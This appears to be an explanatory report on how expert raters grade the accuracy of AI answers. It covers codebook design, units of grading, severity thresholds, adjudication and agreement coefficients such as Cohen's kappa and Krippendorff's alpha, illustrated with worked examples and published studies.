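# Rater agreement and codebook design when experts grade the accuracy of AI answers

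## How an expert's grade becomes a published error rate

Expert grading is a way to measure how often AI systems give wrong answers. Journalists, physicians, lawyers or fact-checkers compare each answer with the evidence and give it a grade such as "accurate" or "contains a significant error". The study's organisers then publish the share of answers with bad grades as an error rate.

Studies use experts because many of the questions people ask AI systems have no answer key. A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam, but grading several paragraphs about a court ruling or a drug interaction takes a reader who knows the subject. That reader has to decide what is wrong and how much it matters. Careful experts differ over how much an error matters because that decision involves a good deal of judgement.

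A rater is a person who grades AI answers by set rules. The codebook is the written form of those rules. It defines the categories, specifies exactly what gets a grade, and gives rules for deciding doubtful cases. Both ideas come from content analysis, a social-science discipline in which researchers "code" texts, or sort them into categories, by explicit rules. Content analysts call a rater a "coder" or an "observer", and researchers in language technology say "annotator".

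### One answer, two grades

In this invented example, someone asks an AI assistant why the Lindhaven bridge is closed. The assistant replies that the bridge closed on 4 March after inspectors found cracks in two support cables, that the city council ordered the closure, and that engineers expect repairs to last until autumn.

In this study the unit, meaning the thing that receives one grade, is the whole answer. If each claim were a unit instead, this answer would receive four grades: one each for the date, the cracks, the council's order and the repairs. The codebook has three grades for whole answers: no inaccuracies, minor inaccuracies, and significant inaccuracies that "could materially mislead the reader". The quoted phrase comes from a real study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. For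 that study, journalists at 22 broadcasters graded AI answers about the news.

Two journalists grade the bridge answer independently. Both find the official closure notice and note that the date, the cracks and the repair estimate are right, but that the regional transport authority ordered the closure and the council had no part in it. The first journalist ticks "minor" because the question was why the bridge closed, and the answer gives the correct reason. The second ticks "significant" because Lindhaven elects a new council in May, and a resident who reads the answer may well blame the council for months of detours.

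The two journalists disagree because of a gap in the codebook's rules. Neither has missed a fact or misread the codebook, so more fact-checking would not resolve the disagreement. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) describes a codebook as a set of definitions, rules of interpretation and background knowledge that also sets the perspective from which raters should read. The Lindhaven codebook mentions "the reader" without specifying which one. The first journalist imagines a reader who wants only the answer to the question asked, while the second imagines a voter who may act on anything in the text.

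### From the grade to the headline

The organisers now have two conflicting grades for one answer and need to settle on one, a step called adjudication. The two journalists can talk until one of them gives way, a senior editor can decide, or a third journalist can grade the answer and the majority wins. The organisers can also adopt a standing rule, such as always using the stricter grade. The final grade is called the reference label, and the study treats it as correct from then on. In a study with one rater per answer, that rater's grade becomes the reference label without adjudication.

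Different ways of adjudicating the same pair of grades can produce different labels, which can change the final percentage substantially. Say the two journalists grade 200 answers and nobody disputes the facts. They agree that 30 answers contain a significant error but split over another 20, all of them cases like the bridge. If the stricter grade prevails, 50 answers fail and the headline reads "AI assistants get one in four news answers seriously wrong". If a senior editor decides, and shares the first journalist's view of what misleads a reader, only 30 fail and the rate is 15%.

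The organisers also choose whether to divide the number of failures by the number of answers or the number of questions. If the assistant had refused to answer another 50 questions, the 50 failures would be 25% of the 200 answers but 20% of the 250 questions. Either figure is defensible, provided the organisers state which one they used.

The published rate depends on the codebook, the raters and the method for settling disputes as well as on the AI system, and someone who reads only the headline can't separate their effects. The rate still isn't arbitrary, because the 30 answers that both journalists failed would probably fail under most sensible codebooks.

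### What content analysts ask of a grading procedure

Content analysts have long faced the same difficulty with newspapers, speeches and television programmes. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) ask whether the data reflect properties of the texts, which other people could also agree on, or only the quirks of the people who read them.

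Reliability is the extent to which different raters, or the same rater on another day, give the same grade to the same unit. Validity is the extent to which the grade measures what it is meant to measure, such as factual error. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a short guide for users of a text-coding program, the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff distinguishes three tests of a coding procedure by the failures each can detect.

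Stability is the weakest of them. A procedure is stable if a rater who grades the same unit again later gives it the same grade. Suppose the second Lindhaven journalist grades the bridge answer again in June without seeing her earlier grade. The election is over, so the slip about the council now seems harmless, and she ticks "minor". The answer and the codebook haven't changed, so the two grades differ because her judgment did.

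Reproducibility, which Krippendorff also calls replicability, is a stricter standard than stability. It requires different raters, working independently from the same written instructions, to give the same grades. A reproducibility test detects inconsistency within individual raters as well as differences between them, so it covers most of what a stability test would find. The two journalists' disagreement about the bridge is a failure of reproducibility.

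The test works only if raters don't discuss the task with one another and have only the written codebook to guide them, and these conditions are easy to break. Krippendorff lists practices that raise agreement without making the procedure more reproducible: recruiting raters who are close acquaintances or have a stake in the outcome, training them thoroughly without documenting the training, letting them discuss how to interpret the rules, and settling doubts by consensus. If the Lindhaven journalists had discussed the bridge over lunch and both ticked "significant", their agreement could have come from the conversation rather than the codebook. Journalists in another city, with only the codebook, might still grade the answer differently. A study also has to measure agreement before adjudication, because afterwards each unit has one label and the data no longer show the disagreement.

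In content analysis, accuracy means how closely the raters' grades match a trusted standard, not whether the AI system's answers are correct. Krippendorff ranks evidence of accuracy above evidence of reproducibility, but he notes that standards are rarely available. A study with a trusted grade for every answer would not need raters, except to test them on a small sample. He therefore recommends reproducibility as the usual measure, and statisticians have devised various coefficients to express it.

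The position is somewhat better than this for AI answers, because graders can often check the facts against a trusted standard, such as the closure notice that shows who closed the bridge. But they have no such document for judging whether a mistake is significant. The closest substitute is a ruling by the people who wrote the codebook, which defines "significant" for that study.

### Raters who agree and are all wrong

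Agreement among graders is easier to test than accuracy, but it doesn't show that their grades are accurate. Suppose an earthquake strikes on 10 May, and on 12 May an AI assistant reports 310 deaths, the official figure that day. Three journalists grade the answer in June, when the official toll has reached 420. Each independently looks up the toll, finds 420, and marks a significant error. They would do the same if they graded the answer again in July, and so would three journalists from another newsroom. The grading is stable and reproducible, but the grade is wrong because the assistant's figure was correct when it answered.

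No measure of agreement could reveal this mistake, because every rater makes it. Comparing the grades with a standard, in this case a record of the official toll on 12 May, would reveal it. A better codebook would prevent it by telling raters to judge each answer by the facts on the date the assistant produced it, as journalists in the EBU study were told to do. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, illustrate the general point with two witnesses who may share a prejudice and so give the same false account of an event.

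Validity can also fail when the raters have every fact right. If they all mark down answers that lack links to sources, and record this under "accuracy", they will agree well with one another, but the published inaccuracy rate will partly measure missing links.

Most methodologists hold that ratings cannot be valid unless they are reliable. Artstein and Poesio reason that when raters contradict one another, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the material. Baden and colleagues partly disagree, arguing that some texts support more than one reading and that a split between raters can correctly reflect this. For example, an AI answer might say that a court "threw out" the case against a mayor when the case collapsed on a technicality. Some readers will understand this correctly, but others will think the court found the mayor innocent. If raters disagree about the sentence,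 their disagreement shows that it can mislead readers. The organisers could add a rule that "threw out" always means a procedural dismissal. The raters would then agree, but the study would no longer record that the sentence misleads some readers. Baden and colleagues call this "buying reliability at the cost of validity".

The objection does not excuse the Lindhaven codebook, where the answer was clear and the doubt came from a vague rule. But it does mean that tightening the rules is sometimes the wrong way to fix low agreement, so the cause needs to be identified first.

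### From film studies to AI evaluation

These methods grew up in research on mass communication. *Milestones in the History of Content Analysis* (Neuendorf, 2002) recounts how, in the early years of sound film, public worry about cinema's influence on American children led to a large research project with money from the Payne Fund. Edgar Dale sorted written descriptions of 1,500 films into ten types and used 300 of them to check the reliability of the sorting. He also trained coders, sent them into cinemas with a coding guide, and accepted only the details that more than one coder reported. Neuendorf credits the political scientist Harold Lasswell, who studied propaganda before and during the Second World War, with methods of pilot testing, coder training and reliability assessment that became models for later practice.

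Krippendorff wrote the discipline's best-known textbook, *Content Analysis*, which first appeared in 1980 and has gone through several editions. He spent his career at the Annenberg School for Communication, part of the University of Pennsylvania, according to the school's *Oral History of Klaus Krippendorff* (2023). In the mid-1990s, researchers in language technology adopted the discipline's methods. They had begun to label texts for meaning and for the structure of conversations, and according to Artstein and Poesio they soon worried about how subjective the labels were. They borrowed their first widely used measure of agreement from content analysis.

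Evaluations of whether AI systems are factual or honest have the same problem, because many of them rely on human labels at some point. In some, experts grade the output directly. For *DeepFact* (2026), researchers recruited specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in long research reports that AI systems had written on questions from the specialists' own fields. Each specialist had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area and had to pass hidden tests to earn full payment. These tests were meant to check accuracy, in Krippendorff's sense, on a small sample.

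In other studies, an automated grader, which is a model or program that does a rater's job, grades most of the output, and people label a sample to check whether the grader can be trusted. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), two authors labelled AI behaviour independently, adjudicated their disagreements, and then tested an automated grader against the adjudicated labels. For *Truth in Contrast* (2026), a language model judged the claims in AI-written biographies, and two people with web access checked the claims from eight biographies in each of three languages.

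Small checks like these are much better than none, but they fall short of the conditions that content analysts set. In both papers the raters were authors, who know far more about what the categories are meant to cover than a stranger could learn from any written codebook. The raters for *Truth in Contrast* spoke neither German nor Hindi, so they read machine translations of the claims in those languages. If a translation changed the meaning of a claim, both raters would see the same altered claim and could agree on the wrong label.

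Testing an automated grader against reference labels also assumes that those labels are correct. If the three journalists' grades from June were the reference labels, an automated grader that correctly accepted the figure of 310 deaths would be marked wrong.

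## Writing the codebook: what is graded and what counts as a significant error

The journalists graded the Lindhaven bridge answer as a whole and had three grades to choose from. The organisers had set both the unit and the scale before the grading began, and both affect the published error rate. With the slip about the city council, the assistant got its only answer wrong if the unit is the whole answer, but it got three out of four claims right if the unit is a single claim.

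Published error totals don't always make clear what was counted as one error. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported 39 "major" errors after five months of asking chatbots about false claims circulating online. Its list has 39 entries, but many cover several chatbots that got the same claim wrong. Counting each wrong answer separately gives more than 60 errors.

### Whole answers, claims, passages and criteria

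Whole answers are the natural unit to grade if the organisers want to know how often a reader comes away with something wrong. They are hard to grade consistently, though, because the rater has to weigh every fault at once. An answer with one wrong date can get the same grade as an answer with nothing right in it.

Some researchers graded sentences instead, but sentences have the same problem on a smaller scale. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information in each sentence that ChatGPT wrote, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Earlier studies handled mixed sentences either by adding a "partly supported" label, which is open to interpretation, or by failing any sentence that contained at least one unsupported piece.

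Min and colleagues graded single pieces of information, which they called "atomic facts". They asked three AI systems to write biographies of 183 people. Freelancers split each biography into atomic facts, starting from a machine-generated draft, and other freelancers compared each fact with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography's score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of all facts, and a system's score is the average across its biographies, excluding refusals. The version of ChatGPT available at the time scored 58%. Two freelancers labelled the same facts in a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the system, without correction for chance.

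Later methods still split answers into claims but check them differently. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE, which replaces the single source with internet searches. Song, in *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation*, presents VeriScore, which also searches the web and is meant for long answers of any kind. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of AI answers about politics and current events whose factuality test uses the same approach. In that test, a model extracts the claims from each answer and keeps only those that make sense on their own, are specific enough to check, contain a single assertion and preserve the original meaning.

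Claims are easier to grade, but a score based on them gives every fact the same weight. A wrong middle name lowers a biography's score as much as an invented criminal conviction. The score also depends on who or what splits the text into claims. Majithia and colleagues found that models generally split a text into two or three more claims than people did. One false claim gives an error rate of 10% if a person splits an answer into ten claims, but less than 8% if a model splits it into thirteen.

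More seriously, an answer can mislead even when every claim in it is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that mixes up people with the same name. Wikipedia supports each fact separately, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, but it leaves readers with a false impression. A codebook that uses claims as units therefore needs a separate question about the answer as a whole.

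Raters can also mark only the faulty passages in an answer, which saves work and records where each error is. But two raters who notice the same error may mark different amounts of text. In the bridge answer, one might mark the words "the city council" and another the whole clause, so the codebook needs a rule for whether those marks count as one error or two. There is also no obvious total to divide the error count by, so the result has to be something like errors per hundred words.

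The remaining option is a rubric, a list of criteria that the answer should meet, such as "names the authority that ordered the closure". Each criterion gets its own grade. Rubrics are good at catching omissions, which raters can miss when they only mark or extract the claims in an answer. Their weakness is that organisers can bundle the criteria into a single verdict, which can greatly raise the failure rate. *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI's announcement of its benchmark, counts an answer as flawed if it has a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. In the NewsBench results, 8.9% of ChatGPT's answers contained a false claim and 25.2% failed the neutrality test, so between 25.2% and 34.1% failed at least one of those two tests, depending on how much the failures overlap.

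Organisers can grade the same answers using more than one unit. *Factcheck-Bench*, for example, labels AI answers at the level of claims, sentences and whole documents. This takes more work, but it lets readers see how much a result depends on the unit.

### From false claims to faulty answers

The two most common units of grading are the claim and the whole answer, and the choice between them can make the same system look reliable or alarming. In May 2026, Wilde and colleagues gave 3,135 prompts to four chatbots and had an automated grader check the claims. In the average answer from Claude Opus 4.7, 4.30% of the claims were false, but 41.1% of the model's answers contained at least one false claim.

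Both figures can be right because a long answer contains many claims, any of which could be false. Claude's answers contained 17 claims on average. If each claim has a 4.3% chance of being false, and one false claim doesn't change the chance of another, the chance that all 17 are true is 0.957¹⁷, or about 47%. The other 53% of answers would contain at least one false claim. The fourth column of this table shows the results of the same calculation for the other three chatbots.

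| Chatbot | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with a false claim, if errors were independent | Answers with a false claim, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 53% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 50% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 30% | 24.6% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 13.9 | 0.85% | 11% | 8.9% |

For every chatbot, the measured share of faulty answers is lower than the calculated one. The most likely reason is that errors cluster. An assistant that confuses two court cases will probably get the judge, the date and the ruling wrong, which produces three false claims but only one faulty answer. Differences in answer length could also explain part of the gap. If half of Claude's answers had 4 claims and half had 30, the average would still be 17, but independent errors would affect only about 45% of the answers. The published averages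 aren't enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

The unit of grading also affects which chatbot ranks last. Claude had the highest rate of false claims, but Grok had the highest share of faulty answers, probably in part because its answers were longer. Both rankings are correct, and readers can use the first to judge how far to trust a single claim and the second to judge how often a full answer will contain an error.

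Raters' mistakes compound in the same way. If a careful rater wrongly flags only 2% of true claims, the chance that she flags none in an answer with 17 true claims is 0.98^17, or 71%. She will find an "error" in the other 29% of such answers. For answers with four true claims, like the one about the bridge, the figure is 8%. A study that compares an assistant that gives short answers with one that gives long answers could therefore find a large difference between them even if neither made an error.

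A false-flag rate of 2% is plausible. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts from one system, PerplexityAI, that their raters had labelled "not supported", and found that the raters were wrong about three of them. Given how often the raters used each label, this suggests that they wrongly flagged about 1.7% of the facts that Wikipedia supported, although an estimate based on three cases is very uncertain.

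One remedy is to require a second rater to confirm every flag. If the two raters' mistakes were independent, both would wrongly flag only 0.04% of true claims, and fewer than 1% of flawless 17-claim answers would fail. But their mistakes won't be fully independent, because two people who consult the same outdated web page will make the same mistake.

### Categories and the order of decisions

After choosing a unit, the organisers have to decide which categories raters can assign to it. The categories should be exhaustive and mutually exclusive, so that each unit fits exactly one, though this is harder to achieve than it sounds.

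NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, uses a simple grading scheme in its *AI False Claims Monitor*. Its analysts take ten false claims that are spreading online and put each one to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. They grade each of the 30 responses as a "debunk" if it refutes the claim, a "non-response" if it neither refutes nor repeats the claim, and "misinformation" if it repeats the claim, even with a warning attached.

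NewsGuard's grades are quick to apply, but they cover only how the chatbot handled the one false claim being tested. When Full Fact asked Grok whether Keir Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK, Grok correctly said no. It then falsely added that Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass", which Full Fact counted as an error. Under NewsGuard's definitions, the same response would probably be graded a debunk, the best grade.

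Full Fact has since begun a broader benchmark. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff graded chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions on five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The criteria overlap, so an outdated benefit rate, for instance, fails on both factuality and timeliness. The overlap does no harm if the organisers report each criterion separately, but anyone who adds up the failures will count some errors twice. Consistency also needs a different unit of grading, because a rater can judge it only by comparing several answers to the same question.

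The charity also published a benchmark answer for each question, which gives raters a common idea of what a good response contains. A rater who writes a benchmark answer after reading the chatbot's response may treat whatever the chatbot mentioned as essential and overlook what it left out. *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics* reduced this risk by having one group of experts write or check a short reference text on each topic and a different group grade the chatbots with those texts as background.

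The codebook for legal answers in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) shows how a fixed order of decisions can keep categories distinct. In spring 2024, the researchers put 202 questions to GPT-4 and to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The legal research site LLRX, in *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI* (2026), advises caution with the results because the products tested appear to be older versions. The grading rules are less dated, and the researchers published them in full.

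Their raters first decide whether an answer is correct. Any false statement makes it incorrect, and an answer that doesn't address the question counts as a refusal. Raters check citations only for correct answers. An answer is "grounded" if the cited sources support it, "ungrounded" if an important statement has no citation, and "misgrounded" if a citation doesn't support the statement it accompanies. For example, a tool might say correctly that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. The answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. If an answer is both ungrounded and misgrounded, raters label it "misgrounded", the more serious fault.

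Magesh and colleagues call an answer a hallucination if it is either incorrect or misgrounded, which is much broader than some definitions in the industry. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and its tool did link to real documents. But when the researchers asked it about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case that another judge had decided. That answer is a hallucination by the researchers' definition, though not by one that counts only invented cases. By their definition, the tool hallucinated on 17% of all the questions.

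Under the fixed order, raters never check the citations in an incorrect answer, so the study can't show how often citations fail overall. But the order also lets people outside the project apply the rules. A fourth rater, who had not discussed the task with the first three or seen their labels, graded 48 of the answers using only the written criteria. This is close to the reproducibility test that Krippendorff recommends. The fourth rater gave the same final label to 41 of the 48, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. The sample is small, but few evaluations of AI answers test their written rules this strictly.

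### Refusals, omissions and dates

Codebooks differ widely in how they grade answers that reject a question's premise. Magesh and colleagues asked for a case in which a pedestrian could face a theft charge for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels. They graded a tool as correct if it replied that it could find no such case. NewsGuard likewise gives its best grade to a chatbot that rejects a false claim. Majithia and colleagues, however, who grade answers to questions about British public services, treat a system as abstaining if it points out a mistaken assumption without answering the question, and they exclude the answer from the factuality score.

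How graders count plain refusals can also change how two systems compare. In the legal study, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 34 of the 202 questions, so they were equally reliable by that measure. But Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, meaning refusals or answers without proper citations, to 128 questions, and Lexis+ AI to only 37. Among the remaining answers, the hallucination rate was 46% for Ask Practical Law AI and 21% for Lexis+ AI. FActScore's results also depend on this choice. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies, and if each refusal counted as zero, its score would fall from 58% to 50%. The BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies their study of AI assistants lists refusing a legitimate news question as a fault in itself.

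Even a minor category can change a system's score. In the FActScore study, raters could label a fact as irrelevant to the biography's subject, and such facts counted against the system. PerplexityAI, which often copied unrelated search results, scored 71.5%, but would have scored about 85% without the irrelevant facts.

Omissions are easy to overlook because raters grade what is on the page. Magesh and colleagues treated an answer that left out relevant information as correct, so long as it said nothing false. FActScore also ignores omissions, so a system can raise its score by including only the claims most likely to be true. The SAFE paper addresses this with a measure that Majithia and colleagues also use. It combines precision, the share of the system's claims that are supported, with recall, which compares the number of supported claims with the number of facts a good answer should contain.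 If a good answer should contain ten facts and the system gives five, all supported, precision is 100% and recall is 50%. The combined score is twice their product divided by their sum, or 67%, whereas FActScore would give 100%.

Grading omissions works only if someone has decided what a good answer should contain, and some omissions are worse than others. Full Fact found that several chatbots gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an answer may be accurate for most readers but wrong for everyone in Scotland. A codebook should specify whether to count this as an omission or a false statement, because raters could reasonably choose either.

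Wilde and colleagues, like the EBU, had raters judge time-sensitive claims as of the date of the answer. This rule settles cases like the earthquake toll, but it is less clear how to grade an answer about a fake photograph that nobody has yet exposed. Full Fact questioned chatbots just before it published its own fact-checks, and counted an answer as wrong if the chatbot accepted a fake image as real. A rater who relied only on the evidence published by that day might have marked the same answer correct. The codebook has to specify whether raters should judge by what was true on the date or by what a diligent reader could have found out.

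Timing also affects attempts to repeat a study. NewsGuard warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that its results will probably change within weeks, partly because chatbots begin to cite new articles that debunk the claims. If a second team gets a lower error rate a month later, the first team's raters weren't necessarily too strict.

### Where a minor error becomes a significant one

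None of these rules would have helped the Lindhaven journalists, who agreed on the facts but disagreed over the word "significant". In this report, the severity line is the boundary between minor and significant errors. To draw it, a team has to specify in its codebook whom an error might mislead and what might happen as a result. Full Fact listed "major" errors without defining "major". In one, a chatbot accepted a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real, and in another, a chatbot mistook an AI-generated image of a political rally for a car boot sale. Readers may well agree that both errors are major, but another team couldn't use the list to grade new answers.

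Organisers can avoid the problem by having no severity line. In the legal study, a false statement makes an answer incorrect "whether material to the response or not". When a question asks for a citation, a year that is off by one is enough to fail the answer. Raters don't have to judge how much an error matters, which probably helped them agree. However, a trivial slip and a reversed Supreme Court ruling count equally in the hallucination rate. Some judgement also remains, because raters checking citations consider only statements that are "relevant and non-trivial" and must decide for themselves which ones qualify.

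A codebook can instead define a significant error by what it might lead the reader to do. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI chatbots and search tools on questions about how to vote. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster NPR, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of all answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. The error rate in a headline could therefore be either figure, depending on whether it includes errors unlikely to mislead a voter, which made up more than half of the faulty answers.

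With this kind of line, raters ask whether someone who followed the answer could lose their vote. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* (2024) describes a similar standard, citing answers about that year's EU election that would have nullified the vote of anyone who acted on them. The direction of an error matters more than its size, because a registration deadline that is a week too late could make someone lose their vote, while one that is a week too early would only make them hurry. Raters still need to know which voter to imagine, because a wrong deadline doesn't harm someone who has already registered.

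Translation researchers judge the severity of an error by how it affects the meaning, rather than by its consequences. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used scheme for grading translations, raters mark each faulty passage, name the type of error and give it a severity. A major error changes the meaning enough to confuse or mislead the reader. A minor error is noticeable, but the reader still gets the right meaning. Major errors lose the translation more points, five times as many in one common version. Raters can compare the translation with the original text, so whether the meaning has changed is often a fairly narrow question. By this test, the slip about the Lindhaven council would be major regardless of the coming election, because the council and the transport authority are different bodies.

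When radiologists grade AI-written reports on medical scans, they often ask whether an error is clinically significant, meaning roughly that it could affect the patient's care. Nobody will dispute the grade of a report that misses a collapsed lung. A report that gives a lump's width as 9 millimetres instead of 7 is harder to grade, because the difference might lead to another scan for a heavy smoker but not for someone else. Two radiologists who imagine different patients can disagree, just as the two journalists did. The organisers can reduce such disagreement by giving raters the patient's history, or by naming the decision that the error would have to change.

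For the bridge answer, the organisers could tell raters to imagine a reader who may act on any statement in the answer, whether or not that statement addresses the question. They should add the error about the council as a worked example, with its grade and the reason for it. Worked examples are most useful for borderline cases, and Magesh and colleagues included several in their codebook. For example, a tool that responds to a false premise with "I cannot find any information on this topic" is correct, but one that responds with "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" has refused.

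### How NewsBench's experts revised their rules

NewsBench is an unusually well-documented attempt to write such rules with experts and measure whether they work. Wilde and colleagues first interviewed senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and current or former government leaders at length to learn how they judge political information in practice, then used the interviews to draft guidelines. Subject specialists, such as a political economist at a think tank and an investigative reporter, tried out the guidelines, and the team revised them until agreement stopped improving. After that, the specialists graded new material independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements.

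The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The table shows the results on the material the team used while developing the rules and on new material it had held back.

| What the experts judged | Alpha during development | Alpha on held-back material |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source (six categories) | 0.82 | 0.83 |
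| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Political lean (left, right or neither) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Whether a claim is true | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The revisions clearly improved agreement on source type, meaning whether a citation is, for example, scholarly, journalistic or commercial. Alpha rose from 0.74 under the first guidelines to 0.82 under the revised ones. Specialists who had taken no part in writing the guidelines reached 0.83 on the held-back citations, so the gain came from the guidelines themselves rather than from experts getting used to one another's way of thinking.

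Raters agreed much less on factual claims than on neutrality, with an alpha of 0.47 during development and 0.39 on the held-back claims. The drop may be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap, but both values are low. It seems odd that experts agreed more about whether an answer is politically neutral than about whether a claim is true. One possible reason is that the neutrality guidelines were a flowchart with named rules and concrete examples, whereas for facts the raters had only a choice between true and false.

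The experts had recorded their reasoning, so Wilde and colleagues could see where they disagreed. Most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard, and few were about the facts. One claim was that "most states openly say" the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts with the same information could grade this claim differently, depending on how much proof they think the word "most" requires. One might accept it because many governments have called for reform. Another might want evidence that at least 97 of the 193 member states have said so, in roughly those terms.

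Under the guidelines, raters were to choose "false" only when the evidence clearly contradicted a claim, and "true" otherwise, including when the claim was ambiguous or experts legitimately disagreed. This default should reduce disagreement, but raters must still decide how strictly to interpret "clearly contradicted". A more specific rule might work better, such as requiring that a claim about "most" countries rest on a count or on a reliable source that says "most".

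Counting doubtful claims as true by default also lowers the error rate. Suppose experts check 1,000 claims, of which 900 are plainly true, 40 plainly false and 60 doubtful. The error rate is 4% if doubtful claims count as true and 10% if they count as false. If each answer contains 17 claims and errors are independent, 50% of answers would have at least one claim graded false at the lower rate, and 83% at the higher rate.

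Some claims that the experts marked true had real faults. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and the automated grader had marked false. In 60% of these cases, the grader was either right or had found a meaningful ambiguity. One claim, for example, stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained in force. The 60% figure covers only claims on which the experts and the grader disagreed, so it doesn't apply to the experts' "true" labels in general. It also doesn't show that the published error rates for the four chatbots are too low, because those rates come from the automated grader, which rejects more claims than the experts do and so pushes the rates up.

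FActScore treats doubtful claims the opposite way. One system wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to various charities. Wikipedia didn't mention any donations, so raters marked the claim as not supported. Under the NewsBench rule, a rater who found no evidence against the donations would have marked the claim true. The two studies' error rates are therefore not comparable, even if both use claims as units and call the result "factuality".

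A "cannot determine" category would let organisers report doubtful claims separately. In the example above, they could publish 4% false and 6% undetermined, which would show readers the range. Raters may overuse the category when checking is tedious, so the codebook should specify how thoroughly they must search before choosing it.

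## Measuring agreement: the coefficients and their disputes

Organisers usually report the agreement between independent grades of the same answers as a single number, such as NewsBench's alphas. Hayes and Krippendorff mention a 1988 review that compared 43 ways to calculate it. Two formulas can give very different results for the same grades, mostly because they define chance agreement differently.

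Suppose two journalists, Ana and Ben, each grade 100 answers from a weak AI assistant and 100 from a strong one. They record only whether each answer contains a significant error.

| | Weak assistant | Strong assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Both find an error | 45 | 5 |
| Neither finds an error | 45 | 85 |
| Only Ana finds an error | 5 | 5 |
| Only Ben finds an error | 5 | 5 |

### Correcting for chance

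Percent agreement, the number of matching grades divided by the number of answers, is 90% for both assistants. But Ana and Ben would match on many answers even if they read none of them. If each flagged a random half of 100 answers, they would match on about 50, and if each flagged a random tenth, they would match on about 82, because both would pass most of the answers.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this, now known as Cohen's kappa:

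κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. As with alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative kappa means the raters agreed less than expected by chance. To get Pₑ, Cohen multiplied the share of answers that one rater flags by the share that the other flags, did the same for the answers they pass, and added the two products. For the weak assistant, Pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. For the strong assistant, Pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

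Two older coefficients use the same formula with a different Pₑ. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S (1954) gives every category equal probability, so with two categories Pₑ is always 0.50 and S is 0.80 for both assistants. Artstein and Poesio point out that a team can raise S by adding categories nobody uses. Eight such categories would raise Ana and Ben's S to 0.89. Scott's pi (1955) calculates Pₑ from the raters' pooled grades, on the assumption that both would guess in the same proportions.

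Pi and kappa are equal here because Ana and Ben flag equally often. The two coefficients differ when one rater is stricter. Suppose Ana alone had flagged all ten disputed answers from the strong assistant, for a total of 15 flags to Ben's 5. They would still agree on 90 answers and pi would still be 0.44, but kappa would rise to 0.46. Hayes and Krippendorff criticize kappa for this, arguing that a consistent difference in strictness is a kind of unreliability and shouldn't improve the score.

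Artstein and Poesio see a use for kappa's way of calculating chance agreement. If an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst both say "buy", their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. However, they recommend pi or alpha for the usual design, in which two raters grade a sample of the answers and one rater grades each of the rest. In that design, the published error rate depends partly on which rater graded which answer, so differences in strictness between raters should count as disagreement.

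### More raters, ordered grades and missing grades

Joseph Fleiss extended the method to more than two raters in 1971. For each answer, Fleiss' kappa uses the share of rater pairs that agree:

Pᵢ = Σ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

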